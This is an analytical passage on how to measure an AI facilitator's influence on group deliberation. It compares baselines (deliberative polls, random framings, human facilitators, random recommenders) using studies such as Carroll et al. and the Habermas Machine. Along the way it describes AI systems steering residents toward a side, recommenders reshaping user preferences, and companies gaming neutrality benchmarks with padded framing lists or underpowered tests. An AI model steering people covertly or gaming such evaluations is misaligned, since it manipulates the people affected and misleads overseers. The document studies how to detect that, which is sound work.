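The poll shift was measured in a different year, among different people, who spent far longer on the subject and met experts and opponents. It is also a before-and-after change, so events in the news could have contributed. Farrar and colleagues note that several earlier polls used "quasi control groups" to check for this, drawn from people who had declined to take part or from a separate sample. People who decline may differ from those who attend, so these groups provide weaker evidence than a randomised control group.

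Deliberative polls are easy to confuse with a baseline because they are also meant to reveal a counterfactual. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* page on a 2022 poll about democratic reform describes the aim as learning what Americans would think "under good conditions". That aim concerns what the whole public would think if it could deliberate well, so the poll doesn't estimate what 25 particular residents would have decided without the AI.

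Opinion shifts after an AI discussion can also correlate strongly with a poll's shifts while differing greatly from them. Suppose average support for three proposals changed by −0.5, 0 and +0.5 points in a poll, and by +0.5, +1 and +1.5 after an AI discussion. The correlation is perfect, because adding the same amount to every shift doesn't affect it. Yet the AI raised support for all three proposals, including the one that lost support in the poll. An AI that made people more receptive to any proposal would steer residents toward the charging points and could still score well. Anyone using this benchmark should also check the average difference between the AI's shifts and the poll's.

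### From similar direction to legitimate influence

Hewitt and colleagues think deliberative polls are legitimate because participants get balanced information, hear from people they disagree with and change their minds for reasons they accept. They argue that if an AI moves opinions in a similar way, there is a prima facie case that its influence is acceptable too. This argument is attractive because people only have to agree on what a fair process looks like, not on which policies are right.

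A deliberative poll's legitimacy comes from how it changes people's minds, but the benchmark compares only where opinions end up. An AI could lower support for the charging points by the same amount whether it explained who owns electric cars or falsely claimed that the chargers often catch fire. Hewitt and colleagues accept that AI models may change minds in very different ways, and they advise against training models to match the polls.

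The AI and the polls could also agree because they share a bias. Experts write the briefings and answer participants' questions, and AI models learn from text that includes expert writing. In Tanzania, deliberation moved opinions slightly closer to what Birdsall and colleagues call "orthodox economics' prescriptions". Participants may have understood the economics better, or they may have absorbed the outlook of the people who informed them. If an AI moved opinions the same way, the shift would be consistent with either explanation.

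An AI that moves opinions in a different direction from the polls isn't necessarily a bad influence either. Hewitt and colleagues point out that it might give people important information that the poll lacked. They recommend investigating large differences case by case, and being especially suspicious of any that benefit the company that made the model. This could happen with some of their own proposals, such as whether chatbots should use people's past conversations without telling them. But a company would benefit from a shift toward "yes" on that proposal whether or not participants in the earlier forum had moved that way.

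The researchers also note limits on where the benchmark applies. It draws on Western liberal democratic traditions, uses only American data, and relies on poll results that go out of date. The researchers left out many immigration questions because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

A good score is evidence of an AI's honesty only to the extent that a manipulative AI would be less likely to get one. Hewitt and colleagues tested the models with minimal instructions, so their experiment can't show whether it would be. Researchers could test this by instructing some models to persuade people dishonestly and seeing whether those models score worse.

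### Current policy as the neutral point

Briefings usually take current policy as the starting point and present arguments for and against changing it. *DeliberationBench* includes a proposal from the 2019 poll to lower the corporate tax rate from 21% to 15%. The rate was 35% until the end of 2017, so a poll held that year would have treated 35% as the starting point and 21% as a large cut, although the case for a 21% rate would have been much the same.

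The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a well-known argument about this kind of baseline in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers' working hours. Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, summarises Sunstein's view that the justices' main mistake was to see the market under common law as part of nature. They used it as the baseline for judging what the state did, so laws that redistributed resources looked like interference. But the market depends on laws too, including property and contract law, so leaving it alone wasn't neutral.

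Bernstein disputes the history. Sunstein's *Reply* (2003) concedes that his article wasn't a work of legal history, though he considers Bernstein's account incomplete. The point about baselines doesn't depend on what the justices believed.

In the town, any car can currently park in the kerb space that the charging points would occupy. Past council decisions created this arrangement, and it benefits people who drive. If the booklet covers only whether the charging points are worth the space, supporters have to justify the change while nobody has to justify the parking. An AI facilitator told to stay close to the booklet would also treat parking as the default, and comparing the facilitator with people who read the booklet wouldn't reveal the problem.

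There are still good reasons to describe current policy. Residents will get it if they vote no, and some have made plans around it. Any replacement, such as equal spending in every district, would also assume some idea of fairness. Organisers can reduce the problem by presenting current policy as an option that has to be argued for. The New Haven survey did something like this by asking people to rate maintaining, expanding and ending the airport's passenger service.

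### Can an AI be neutral in its own right?

An AI can also end up treating current policy as the neutral point. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) consider an AI asked how much of a budget should go to schools. It could avoid taking a position by replying that the current share is 30%, but people might think it was endorsing 30%. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, because inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.

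Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend approximating neutrality. They compare eight ways to do this on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and respect for users' control, and none satisfies all five criteria. "Reasonable pluralism", in which the AI presents every reasonable viewpoint, is the closest to a briefing. Somebody still has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable, as a committee does for a briefing booklet. The answers can also become too long to follow, and presenting views side by side can make a weak one look as credible as a strong one.

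"Uniform neutrality" does better on their criteria, failing only on users' control. It requires an AI to respond in much the same way whatever it knows about the person asking. This test is too weak for a facilitator, because an AI that gave every group the same slanted summary would pass it while shifting all their views in the same direction.

One advantage of a public briefing over an AI's live messages is that residents, journalists and campaigners can read it before the event and point out missing arguments, which the organisers can then add. Everyone gets the same text, so critics have only one document to check. An AI running 40 groups writes a different set of messages for each, and none of them exist until the discussions begin. Publishing the transcripts lets people object only after the residents have voted.

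A booklet can be inspected in advance, which is a good reason to prefer it to an AI as a source of information but doesn't make it fair. Few residents will read it critically, and a missing option is harder to notice than a bad argument. The town could give an AI facilitator some of the same protection by having advocates on both sides approve its instructions and opening summary beforehand, but they couldn't approve the replies it would give during the discussion.

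## Comparing with a random draw of framings

The random-framing baseline suits people who doubt that an issue has one fair account, the kind a briefing booklet's committee tries to write. Even if every way of presenting the charging points frames them somehow, researchers can compare the AI's framing with framings drawn at random.

An experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) shows why this might be necessary. Participants imagined a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes for fighting it. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 people who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 people read about the same programmes described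 in terms of deaths, so the certain programme meant that 400 people would die. Only 22% of them chose it.

Neither wording is obviously neutral. Suppose an AI described the programmes in its own words and 50% of people chose the certain programme. The AI lowered support for that programme by 22 points compared with the "saved" wording, but raised it by 28 points compared with the "die" wording. The random-framing baseline gives each wording an equal chance, so it is the average of the two levels of support, 47%. Against this baseline, the AI raised support by 3 points.

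### How to run the comparison

Researchers first list the framings and assign each a probability. For the charging points, they might write four openings and give each a probability of one in four. The following invented numbers are the average support under each opening after the discussions.

| What the opening emphasises | Average support |
|---|---|
| Fairness between districts | 40% |
| Cost to the town | 50% |
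| Convenience for drivers | 60% |
| The climate | 70% |

A computer draws one framing for each group in the random-framing condition. Other groups, also chosen at random, get an AI that presents the issue in its own way.

The discussions should differ only in how the framing is chosen, so the cleanest design uses the same AI in both conditions. In one, the AI chooses how to present the issue. In the other, its instructions require it to use a framing that the computer drew at random, both in its opening and in its summaries. Any difference between the conditions then comes from the AI's choice of framing.

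If p_k is the probability of framing k and μ_k is the average outcome of groups that get it, the mean and spread of the baseline are

μ = Σ p_k μ_k

σ = √( Σ p_k (μ_k − μ)² )

Here μ is 55% and σ is √125, or 11.2 points. Suppose the groups whose AI chose its own framing average 60%. The influence estimate is 60 − 55 = +5 points, and the standardised distance is

d = (E[Y(AI)] − μ) / σ = 5 / 11.2 = 0.45

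So the AI's effect is well within the range that a change of opening could produce. As with human facilitators, σ should exclude variation due to who is in each group, so each framing needs to be tried with several groups.

An estimate of zero could again hide large effects, for instance if the AI stressed the climate in half of its groups and fairness in the other half. The town would want to know if the AI chose the framing according to who was in the group, so researchers should also look at how much the AI's groups differ from one another.

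### Why 19 random framings are too few

Suppose researchers suspect that the AI raises support. They can test this by asking how surprising its result would be if its framing were just one more draw from the same source as the random ones. With K random framings, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random framings with support at least as high as the AI's) / (K + 1)

If the AI's framing is an ordinary draw, it has the same chance of producing the highest support as each of 19 random framings, so it would come top one time in 20 by luck. The p-value therefore can't fall below 1/20, or 0.05, even when the AI's framing beats all the others. With 20 random framings the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048. With 99 it is 0.01, and with only four it is 0.2. Researchers who want to detect a shift in either direction would usually double the p-value, so they need at least 40 random framings to get below 0.05.

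Running more groups under each framing makes each average more precise but doesn't solve this, because the AI's framing is still ranked against only 19 others. The test can also miss large effects. If the results of the random framings follow a normal distribution and the AI's result is two standard deviations above their mean, it will exceed all 19 only about 65% of the time.

Another test needs far fewer framings because it treats the list of framings as fixed. Suppose 40 groups get the AI's own framing and 40 get framings from the lottery. Researchers calculate the difference between the two averages, then shuffle the labels "AI" and "lottery" among the 80 groups thousands of times, recalculating the difference each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. There are about 10²³ ways to divide 80 groups in half, so p can be tiny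 even if the lottery has only four framings.

A low p-value in the shuffling test shows that the AI's groups reached different outcomes from groups whose framings came from this particular random draw. It doesn't show that the AI's framing is unusual among the ways people might present the issue, which the ranking test addresses. A company could run a ranking test with four framings, too few for any result to be significant, and truthfully report that its AI "did not differ significantly from random framings."

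### How much framing matters in a group

Each person in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment answered alone and saw only one version of the problem. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, argue that experiments like this exaggerate how much framing matters in the real world, because most of them show people a single frame or none. In politics, people usually hear from both sides. One side might describe limits on urban growth as a way to protect green space, while the other talks about the economic cost.

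Chong and Druckman ran experiments on urban growth and on whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. They varied which frames people saw, how strong the frames were and how often people saw them. Competition between frames changed their effects without eliminating them, and a frame's strength mattered more than repetition. This suggests the choice of framings for a lottery will matter, because four weak arguments could give almost identical results, while the results from four strong ones could differ widely.

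In Druckman and Nelson's experiment, people read one of two differently framed articles about campaign finance. Conversation then removed the framing effect, but only in groups that mixed readers of the two versions. In a random-framing experiment, everybody in a group gets the same framing, as in the groups where the effect survived. But the residents also arrive with their own opinions. If one of them knows who owns the electric cars, the group will probably hear about fairness whichever opening it gets.

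Researchers therefore need to measure σ after groups have talked, since a figure from a survey of people reading alone could be far too large. Suppose discussion halves the distance between each framing's result and the mean, so that support averages 47.5%, 52.5%, 57.5% and 62.5%. The mean is still 55%, but σ halves to 5.6. An AI whose groups average 60% now has a standardised distance of 0.89, twice what it was before, although its effect in points hasn't changed.

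If the AI repeats its own framing in every summary, the effect of that framing may fade less than the effect of a randomly drawn one. This is another reason to require the AI to use the drawn framing throughout the discussion.

The AI experiments on charity donations, hiring decisions and the Habermas Machine didn't draw framings at random. Spada and Vreeland's experiment at Yale came closer because it randomly assigned each moderator one of three positions. If each position were equally likely, the long paper's average share of the vote would be about 19%, so an AI whose groups gave the long paper 30% would be at +11 percentage points. But with only three positions, the ranking test couldn't produce a p-value below 0.25.

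### The random recommender

A close precedent for this baseline comes from recommender systems, the programs that decide which posts or videos people see next. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether such a system would change people's preferences in unwanted ways before it was released to them. Any selection of content may change preferences somewhat, so they had much the same problem as a researcher looking for an unframed description of the charging points.

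Ideally, they would compare against how a person's preferences would develop if the person could see and take in all the available content. Since nobody can do that, they use a recommender that chooses at random, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender. They call the preference changes that happen under it "natural preference shifts."

"Natural" preferences can still change. In the simulation, preferences also drifted under the random recommender, opposite to the direction the other recommenders pushed them. Comparing people only with their own starting point would have missed this.

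To measure how far a recommender departs from natural shifts, Carroll and colleagues take the items that users chose under it and score them twice. One score uses the preferences that users developed with this recommender, and the other uses those they would have had with the random one. In their notation, the distance is

D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t(recommender) − x_t · u_t(random) ]

where x_t describes the item a user chose at step t, u_t describes the user's preferences at that step, and the product of the two is the user's engagement with the item. If a recommender has taught people to like whatever it shows them, the first score will be high and the second low.

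The test used simulated users and three main kinds of recommender. A short-sighted one maximised engagement at each step, a long-term one maximised engagement over the whole interaction, and a penalised version of the long-term one also had to choose items that suited users' initial and natural preferences. The results below are averages over 1,000 simulated histories, and the last row shows the difference between the two scores.

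| | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement under the preferences users developed | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Engagement under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Distance from natural shifts | 3.70 | 8.58 | 0.71 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but users with natural preferences would have disliked what it showed them. The penalty removed most of that mismatch but lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this a "slight expense", although it is a drop of about 30%.

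These results show that the method can detect and reduce a push in a simulation built to contain one. The researchers made simulated users more predictable when they held certain preferences, which gave the recommenders an incentive to push users toward those preferences. The experiment doesn't show how strongly real recommenders push real users.

It also gives researchers a reason to be wary of saving money by having language models play the residents. Nobody can observe preferences directly in real life, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from users' choices. The model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it estimated a distance of 3.5 for the unpenalised long-term recommender when the true figure was 8.6. A simulation of residents could similarly rank two facilitators correctly and still greatly understate how much one of them steers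 people.

Carroll and colleagues use natural shifts as one example of "safe shifts", meaning changes that they trust not to be especially harmful. They admit that any list of safe shifts is unlikely to be exhaustive, so their method will penalise some harmless recommenders, and they suggest treating a large distance as a reason to investigate. The same caution applies to an AI facilitator, which could move residents further than any framing on the list by pointing out that the town had counted the cost of the charging points twice.

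A random recommender draws from a set of content that exists before the experiment begins, whereas nobody has a catalogue of every way to present the charging points. The recommender's results still depend on what is in that set, so if 80% of the videos about electric cars praise them, random viewing will be favourable too.

### Choosing one of the mediator's own drafts at random

When an AI mediator writes several drafts, those drafts can serve as the set of framings to draw from. The Habermas Machine, for example, writes 16 candidate statements and chooses one through a simulated election. Giving the group a randomly chosen candidate instead would show what the election adds.

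*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this kind on the system's predecessor. The full version generated 16 statements, predicted how strongly each member would agree with each, and chose the one with the highest predicted average. The comparison version used the same language model but generated only one statement, which amounts to picking a draft at random. Participants rated statements from both versions on a seven-point scale.

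They agreed more with the selected statements, with a regression coefficient of 0.12 and a standard error of 0.047 (p = 0.011). If the coefficient is a difference in log-odds, as is usual for the logistic model the paper describes, selection raised the odds of a higher rating by about 13% (95% confidence interval 3% to 24%). Fine-tuning the language model on highly rated statements had a larger effect, as the comparison version beat a model with only a few examples in its prompt by 0.40, or about 49% in odds on the same assumption.

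Bakker and colleagues also tried choosing the draft that the least satisfied member would like best, but found no reliable difference in how much people agreed. Perhaps the 16 drafts were too similar for the rule to matter, or the predictions were too rough to distinguish between the drafts.

In 1,047 rounds of deliberation, Tessler and colleagues ran ablations on the Habermas Machine, removing parts of the system to see what the fine-tuning and the model that predicts members' rankings each contributed. The simulated election appears to have contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements, the reverse of the order in the 2022 experiment. The two results could both be right, since the newer system combines rankings instead of averaging predicted scores. The main article doesn't say how large the election's contribution was.

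*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session on compulsory voting in which statements from four versions of the system competed. The full system's statement won the first round. After the participants wrote criticisms, a revision from a fine-tuned model without the simulated election won the second. The revised statements were nearly identical, so the second result is weak evidence about which version is better.

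The winner of the first round is more relevant to steering because it included an idea that no participant had written down, that the government should encourage people to vote without forcing them. If only one of the drafts contained that idea, a random choice would have left it out 15 times in 16, and the group would probably have discussed something else.

These experiments measured how much people agreed with the statements. To measure steering, researchers would need to score each draft's stance, for example from 0 (against the charging points) to 100 (in favour), and compare the chosen draft with the average:

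shift from selection = s(chosen) − (s_1 + … + s_16) / 16

If the drafts average 55 and the chosen ones average 62 over many groups, selection makes the statements seven points more favourable. To test whether that also changes the residents' votes, researchers could randomly give some groups the chosen draft and others a random one.

Neither comparison can detect a bias that all 16 drafts share, because a random draft would have it too. Bakker and colleagues have some evidence that the statements depend on what members write, although a statement can do that and still lean to one side. They sometimes left one or two members' opinions out of the prompt without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale than the members whose opinions were included, but rated the statements' quality about the same.

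### How the result depends on the list

The most serious objection to the random-framing baseline is that whoever writes the list can change the result. Go back to the four openings, which gave 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% support and a mean of 55%. An AI whose groups average 60% is at +5. Now suppose somebody adds two paraphrases of the climate opening, and each of them also produces 70% support. With equal chances for all six, the mean is

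(40 + 50 + 60 + 70 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 60

The AI's influence estimate falls from +5 to 0, although neither the AI nor its groups have changed. Adding two paraphrases of the fairness opening instead would lower the mean to 50% and raise the estimate to +10. A company that wanted its AI to look neutral could keep adding paraphrases until the mean matched the AI's result.

The Habermas Machine's voting rule keeps near-identical statements from distorting its election, but an average has no such protection, since every copy adds weight.

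The obvious repair is to group framings by meaning, give each group the same probability, and divide that probability among its paraphrases. The result then depends on which framings count as paraphrases. If the three climate openings form one group, they would share a probability of one in four, and the mean would return to 55%. But a critic could argue that convenience and the climate belong in the same group, because both are benefits of the charging points. There would then be three groups, with averages of 40%, 50% and 65%. The mean would be 51.7%, and the AI would be at +8.3.

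Researchers can report a range instead of settling on one set of probabilities. Whatever weights people choose for the four openings, mean support lies between 40% and 70%. An AI at 60% could therefore be anywhere from 10 points below the mean to 20 points above it, so the direction of its influence depends on the weights. An AI at 75% would be above the mean under every weighting, which is a stronger result, though it could still change if somebody added a framing that produced 90% support. At a minimum, researchers should publish the result for each framing separately so that readers can apply their own weights.

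### Should absurd framings count?

A list of every way to present the charging points would have to include ridiculous ones, such as a warning that they will attract lightning. Suppose such an opening reduces support to 10%. Adding it to the original four lowers the mean to 46%, and the AI's estimated influence rises from +5 to +14.

Suppose we balance it with an absurd framing on the other side, an opening that promises every resident a free car and produces 100% support. With both additions, the mean is 55% again, but σ rises from 11.2 to 27.5 points, so the AI's standardised distance falls from 0.45 to 0.18. Bad framings make the AI look more ordinary, just as badly trained human facilitators do.

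Most people would leave these out, and a reasonable rule is to include only framings that an informed person might sincerely use. But applying this rule means judging which views are reasonable, a problem briefing committees already have. A framing based on drivers' right to free parking might seem absurd to a cyclist and obvious to a shopkeeper. The lottery assigns each group its framing, but the organisers still choose which framings to include in the draw.

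### Who writes the list?

The company that sells the AI is a poor choice to write the list of framings, since it benefits if the AI's results look average. Whoever writes the list should fix the framings and their probabilities before anyone sees the AI's results.

The town could ask campaigners on each side to submit two framings. This gives both sides equal weight, and campaigners are unlikely to miss their own best arguments. But the mean would then depend on how persuasively they write. If the supporters' framings both give 70% and the opponents' both give 40%, the mean is 55%. If the opponents write less persuasively and their framings give 50%, the mean rises to 60%. The measured influence of an AI whose groups average 60% then falls from +5 points to 0, although the AI has not changed. This method also leaves out residents who belong to neither campaign, such as those who would rather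 spend the money on buses.

The framings could also come from the residents. Each member of a group could write a short opinion before the discussion, and a computer could choose one at random to open the discussion. Nobody outside the group would then write the framings, and common views would be chosen more often than rare ones.

Bakker and colleagues made a similar comparison. Participants in groups of four rated the AI's statements and the other members' written opinions. A person's average rating of those opinions is the rating we would expect them to give one drawn at random. The AI's statements had a higher average 78% of the time. The AI had an advantage, though, because its statements were meant to win agreement and the members' opinions weren't. The ratings also measured how much people agreed with a text after reading it, so they can't show which way an opening would move a discussion.

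Drawing from residents' opinions has its own bias, because it favours arguments people already know. If nobody in the group has thought about which districts own the electric cars, the fairness framing can't be drawn. An AI that raised it would look like an outlier even if the residents needed to know about it.

### A fair lottery still steers each group

Even with a perfect list of framings, each with its stated chance of being drawn, a random draw wouldn't be neutral for participants, because every group would still hear the issue from one side. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the share choosing the certain programme averaged 47% across the two wordings, but neither group chose it at that rate.

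The effects of random framings, like the biases of independent human facilitators, largely cancel out if the town pools the votes of many groups, but not if each group decides for a different town. Average support is 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% depending on the framing drawn, so a typical group would reject the charging points under the fairness opening, split evenly under cost, and approve them under convenience or climate. A town that went without charging points because its group happened to draw the fairness opening could reasonably complain, even though every town had the same odds.

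This is a good reason to use the lottery for experiments but not for real decisions. A town that wanted to treat each group more fairly could present all four framings to everyone and randomise only their order. The order might still affect the result, as it did when pollsters asked Americans about Communist reporters, but every resident would hear the case about fairness before voting.

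## How the verdict changes when the baseline changes

Most experiments on AI facilitators use a single baseline, so readers can't tell whether a different one would have changed the result. Alsobay and colleagues compared one AI facilitator with three alternatives at once. Their results show how much the size of an effect, and possibly its direction, can depend on the comparison.

### Three baselines in one experiment

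The researchers recruited 1,475 Americans online and formed 281 groups of five, with the other 70 people acting as facilitators. Each group had ten minutes to choose, by text chat, which of three fictional cities (Eldoron, Myloria or Cragnio) should host an international sporting event.

This was a hidden profile task with 30 facts about the cities, and each member saw 14 or 15 of them. If a favourable fact counts as +1, an unfavourable one as −1 and a neutral one as 0, the full set gives Eldoron 6 points, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But in each member's own set, Myloria had 3 points and the other cities had only 1 or 2, so everyone began with a reason to prefer Myloria over Eldoron, the correct choice.

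Each group was randomly assigned to one of four conditions. Seventy groups had no facilitator. Another 71 saw a single message at the start, telling them that people might have different information and to encourage everyone to share it. In 70 groups a sixth participant acted as facilitator, and in the last 70 the facilitator was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is now several generations old.

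The human and AI facilitators had the same core instructions, to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. Neither saw any of the facts. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Group members knew which kind of facilitator they had, so the comparison includes any effect of the AI label.

The main outcome was how many of the 30 facts a group's members mentioned.

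| Baseline | Facts shared, compared with no facilitator | AI's effect against this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | – | +2.90 |
| One-time message | +1.32 | +1.58 |
| Lay human facilitator | +0.43 | +2.47 |

The identity that links baselines gives the AI's effect relative to the message as 2.90 − 1.32 = 1.58. It also gives the AI's effect relative to the human.

The AI's effect was positive and statistically significant against all three baselines, but almost twice as large against no facilitator as against the message, which was one sentence of written advice. The point estimates suggest that the message achieved nearly half of what the AI did, but the message's effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 3.0 facts.

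The AI seems to have worked partly by calling on individual members. It addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of AI-facilitated groups, 47% of human-facilitated groups and 39% of unaided groups.

The AI also wrote far more than the average human, sending about seven messages of 79 words each compared with nine messages of nine words. The comparison with a human therefore combines the effect of the content of the AI's messages with the effect of its ability to type some 550 words in ten minutes. GPT-4o also counted the facts, which might favour the groups it facilitated if members who answered its questions phrased facts in ways it could recognise more easily.

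### More facts but no clear change in decisions

The results look different when the outcome measured is the group's decision. The reported percentages correspond to 22 of 70 unaided groups choosing Eldoron, compared with 15 of 71 groups with the message, 21 of 70 with a human and 16 of 70 with the AI.

| Baseline | Chose the best city under the baseline | Chose it with the AI | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
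|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 31% | 23% | −8.6 | −23 to +6 |
| One-time message | 21% | 23% | +1.7 | −12 to +15 |
| Lay human facilitator | 30% | 23% | −7.1 | −22 to +7 |

The AI appears to make decisions worse compared with no facilitator or a human, and slightly better compared with the message. None of this is established. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is

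√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The standard error of the difference between the AI and unaided groups is √(0.229 × 0.771/70 + 0.314 × 0.686/70), or 7.5 percentage points. The confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of −8.6, so it includes zero. The other two intervals also include zero, and the researchers found no significant difference between the four conditions in an overall test (p = 0.42).

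These figures can't show whether the AI harmed the groups' decisions, because the data are compatible with no harm and also with a fall of 20 points. The experiment would have needed about 420 groups in each condition, six times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 8.6 points.

Alsobay and colleagues also added up the favourable and unfavourable facts that each group's members mentioned, to work out which city the group would have chosen on that basis. Eldoron would have won in 63% of the AI's groups, compared with 60% of unaided groups, 48% of those with the message and 47% of those with a human. The AI's estimated effect on this measure is positive against all three baselines, although these differences, too, could be due to chance (p = 0.13). So the apparent direction of the AI's effect depends on the outcome measured as well as the baseline.

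Groups in every condition often had the facts they needed and still chose another city. In the researchers' statistical model, one more point in Eldoron's favour multiplies the odds of choosing it over Myloria by about 1.5, while one more point in Myloria's favour roughly halves them. Since everyone started out preferring Myloria, they may have paid more attention to facts about it.

A facilitator that draws out one good fact about each city could leave a group further from the right choice, because 1.48 × 0.48 is about 0.7, which is less than 1. This is only a possibility, because the model shows which facts and choices occurred together, not what caused the choices. In the hiring experiment, facilitated groups chose correctly more often, so the problem doesn't occur in every hidden profile task.

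Participants rated the AI above the human for drawing out information and summarising it, but found it more distracting. Their preferences also depended on their own point of comparison. When the researchers asked what kind of facilitation they would want next time, they tended to choose the kind they had just had.

### One town and four baselines

Suppose all four main baselines are available for the charging-point proposal. In this example, where the numbers are again invented, support averages 56% in groups with the AI, 52% in unaided groups, 58% in groups with a trained human facilitator and 46% among people who only read the briefing booklet. Groups that get a randomly drawn framing average 50%, with a standard deviation of 6 points between framings.

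| Baseline | Support under the baseline | AI's influence | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | +4 | What would change if the town added an AI to discussions that nobody leads? |
| Human facilitator | 58% | −2 | What would change if the AI replaced the person the town hires? |
| Briefing alone | 46% | +10 | How far do residents end up from people who have only read vetted information? |
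| Random framings | 50% | +6 | Does the AI's way of presenting the issue favour one side, compared with the listed framings? |

All four figures are correct. The AI steers groups toward the charging points relative to three of the baselines and slightly away from them relative to the fourth.

A residents' association that meets without a facilitator would see a change of +4 if it started using the AI. For a town that already pays facilitators, the change would be −2, because it would be replacing a person who raises support by six points with an AI that raises it by four.

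The +10 is the largest figure, but six of the ten points come from discussion alone, perhaps because tenants explain that they have nowhere to charge a car at home. Whoever wrote the booklet might not have thought of that. If so, moving away from its vetted information was an improvement.

The random-framing figure has a standardised distance of 6/6 = 1. If support is normally distributed across framings, about 16% of framings would produce at least as much support as the AI's does. The AI's presentation is therefore fairly favourable to the charging points, but not extraordinary.

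If the groups with random framings have the same AI, this baseline also helps to explain the effect of adding the AI:

56 − 52 = (56 − 50) + (50 − 52) = 6 − 2

When the framing is chosen at random, the AI lowers support by two points compared with unaided discussion, perhaps by drawing out quiet opponents. Letting the AI choose the framing raises support by six points from there, for a net increase of four over unaided discussion. A town that looked only at the net increase would underestimate how strongly the AI's choice of framing pushes groups, and wouldn't know that it could remove that push by requiring the AI to pick its framing at random from the list.

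A large influence estimate also doesn't mean the AI would change the town's decision. The charging points win a majority whether the AI, a human or nobody runs the discussion, so that choice doesn't affect the result. People who only read the booklet would reject them, but discussion without a facilitator would be enough to reverse that. If support after discussion without a facilitator were 49%, the same four-point effect would decide the vote. And if the AI ran a hundred groups, the shift common to all of them wouldn't cancel out.

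Real estimates would also have margins of error. Suppose results vary between groups with a standard deviation of 10 points, apart from any effect of framing, and each condition has 40 groups. The 95% margin is then about 4.4 points for comparisons with unaided or human-led groups and 4.8 points for comparisons with randomly framed groups. The town could be fairly confident that the AI's framing favours the charging points, but it couldn't rule out that adding the AI makes no difference. If the AI's 40 groups happened to include unusually keen residents, all four estimates would be too high.

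### When the baseline is another AI

A town that has already decided to use AI may only want to know which kind to use. *Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how two AI facilitators affect group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme when they talk.

The participants were 16 master's students in four groups of four. Each group held two 15-minute discussions by text, one with each AI. One discussion was about making homeowners improve the energy performance of their buildings, and the other about expanding offshore wind power in the North Sea. The chat froze every two and a half minutes so the AI could post a message.

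The control was a conventional facilitator, which the researchers call "supportive AI". It summarised common ground and remaining disagreements, then suggested a compromise or a next step. The other version, "deliberative AI", had profiles of typical citizens that the researchers built from a Dutch climate survey of more than 12,000 people. In each round it chose a kind of person whose views were missing from the discussion, showed the group a card describing that person, and raised objections from their point of view. Both versions ran on the same language model, DeepSeek-V4, and could search the same documents for evidence.

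With the supportive AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, whereas most groups became more moderate with the deliberative AI. Xia and colleagues suggest that deliberative AI can reduce polarisation, but they call their findings descriptive, not conclusive. Four groups are too few to support a stronger claim. Even if all four had polarised less with the deliberative AI, a two-sided sign test, which counts how many groups moved each way, would give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

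Studying more groups would make the comparison between the two AIs more precise, but it wouldn't show how either compares with no AI. Suppose groups move four points toward their original side with the supportive AI and two points away from it with the deliberative AI. The AIs differ by six points whatever unaided groups would have done, but each AI's effect depends on that baseline. If unaided groups would also have moved four points toward their side, the supportive AI made no difference and the deliberative AI prevented polarisation. If unaided groups would have moved two points away, the deliberative AI made no difference and the supportive AI caused the polarisation.

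The groups' opinions became more moderate with the deliberative AI, but this before-and-after change doesn't show that the AI was the cause. People who start with unusually strong opinions often give milder answers when asked again, whatever happens in between.

Using the same model and documents in both conditions makes it easier to attribute a difference to the facilitators' roles. It also hides any bias the two conditions share, such as a favourable account of wind power in the documents.

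This would be a bigger problem if AI facilitators became so common that researchers always used the previous version as the control. If each new version raised support for the charging points by one point over the last, no single comparison would look alarming. But the differences add up, by the identity that links baselines, so after five updates support would be five points higher than with the original version. Researchers could work out the difference from unaided groups only if someone had compared the original version with unaided groups.

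### Causing a shift and wronging a group

None of these comparisons can show by itself that an AI treated residents badly. Philosophers who study coercion also need to distinguish changing someone's situation from wronging them, and many use baselines to do it.

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) gives the most influential account of coercion. It draws on the common idea that threats coerce people while offers don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a threat would make its recipient worse off than some baseline, whereas an offer would not. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "expected" can mean either what people predict will happen or what morality requires.

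Nozick's best-known example is a slave owner who beats a slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day the owner promises not to beat him the next morning if, and only if, the slave performs some task. This is an offer relative to what the slave would predict, because it gives him a way to avoid a beating, but a threat relative to what morality requires, because nobody should be beating or enslaving him at all. When the two baselines give different verdicts, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, here the moral one, so the proposal counts as a threat.

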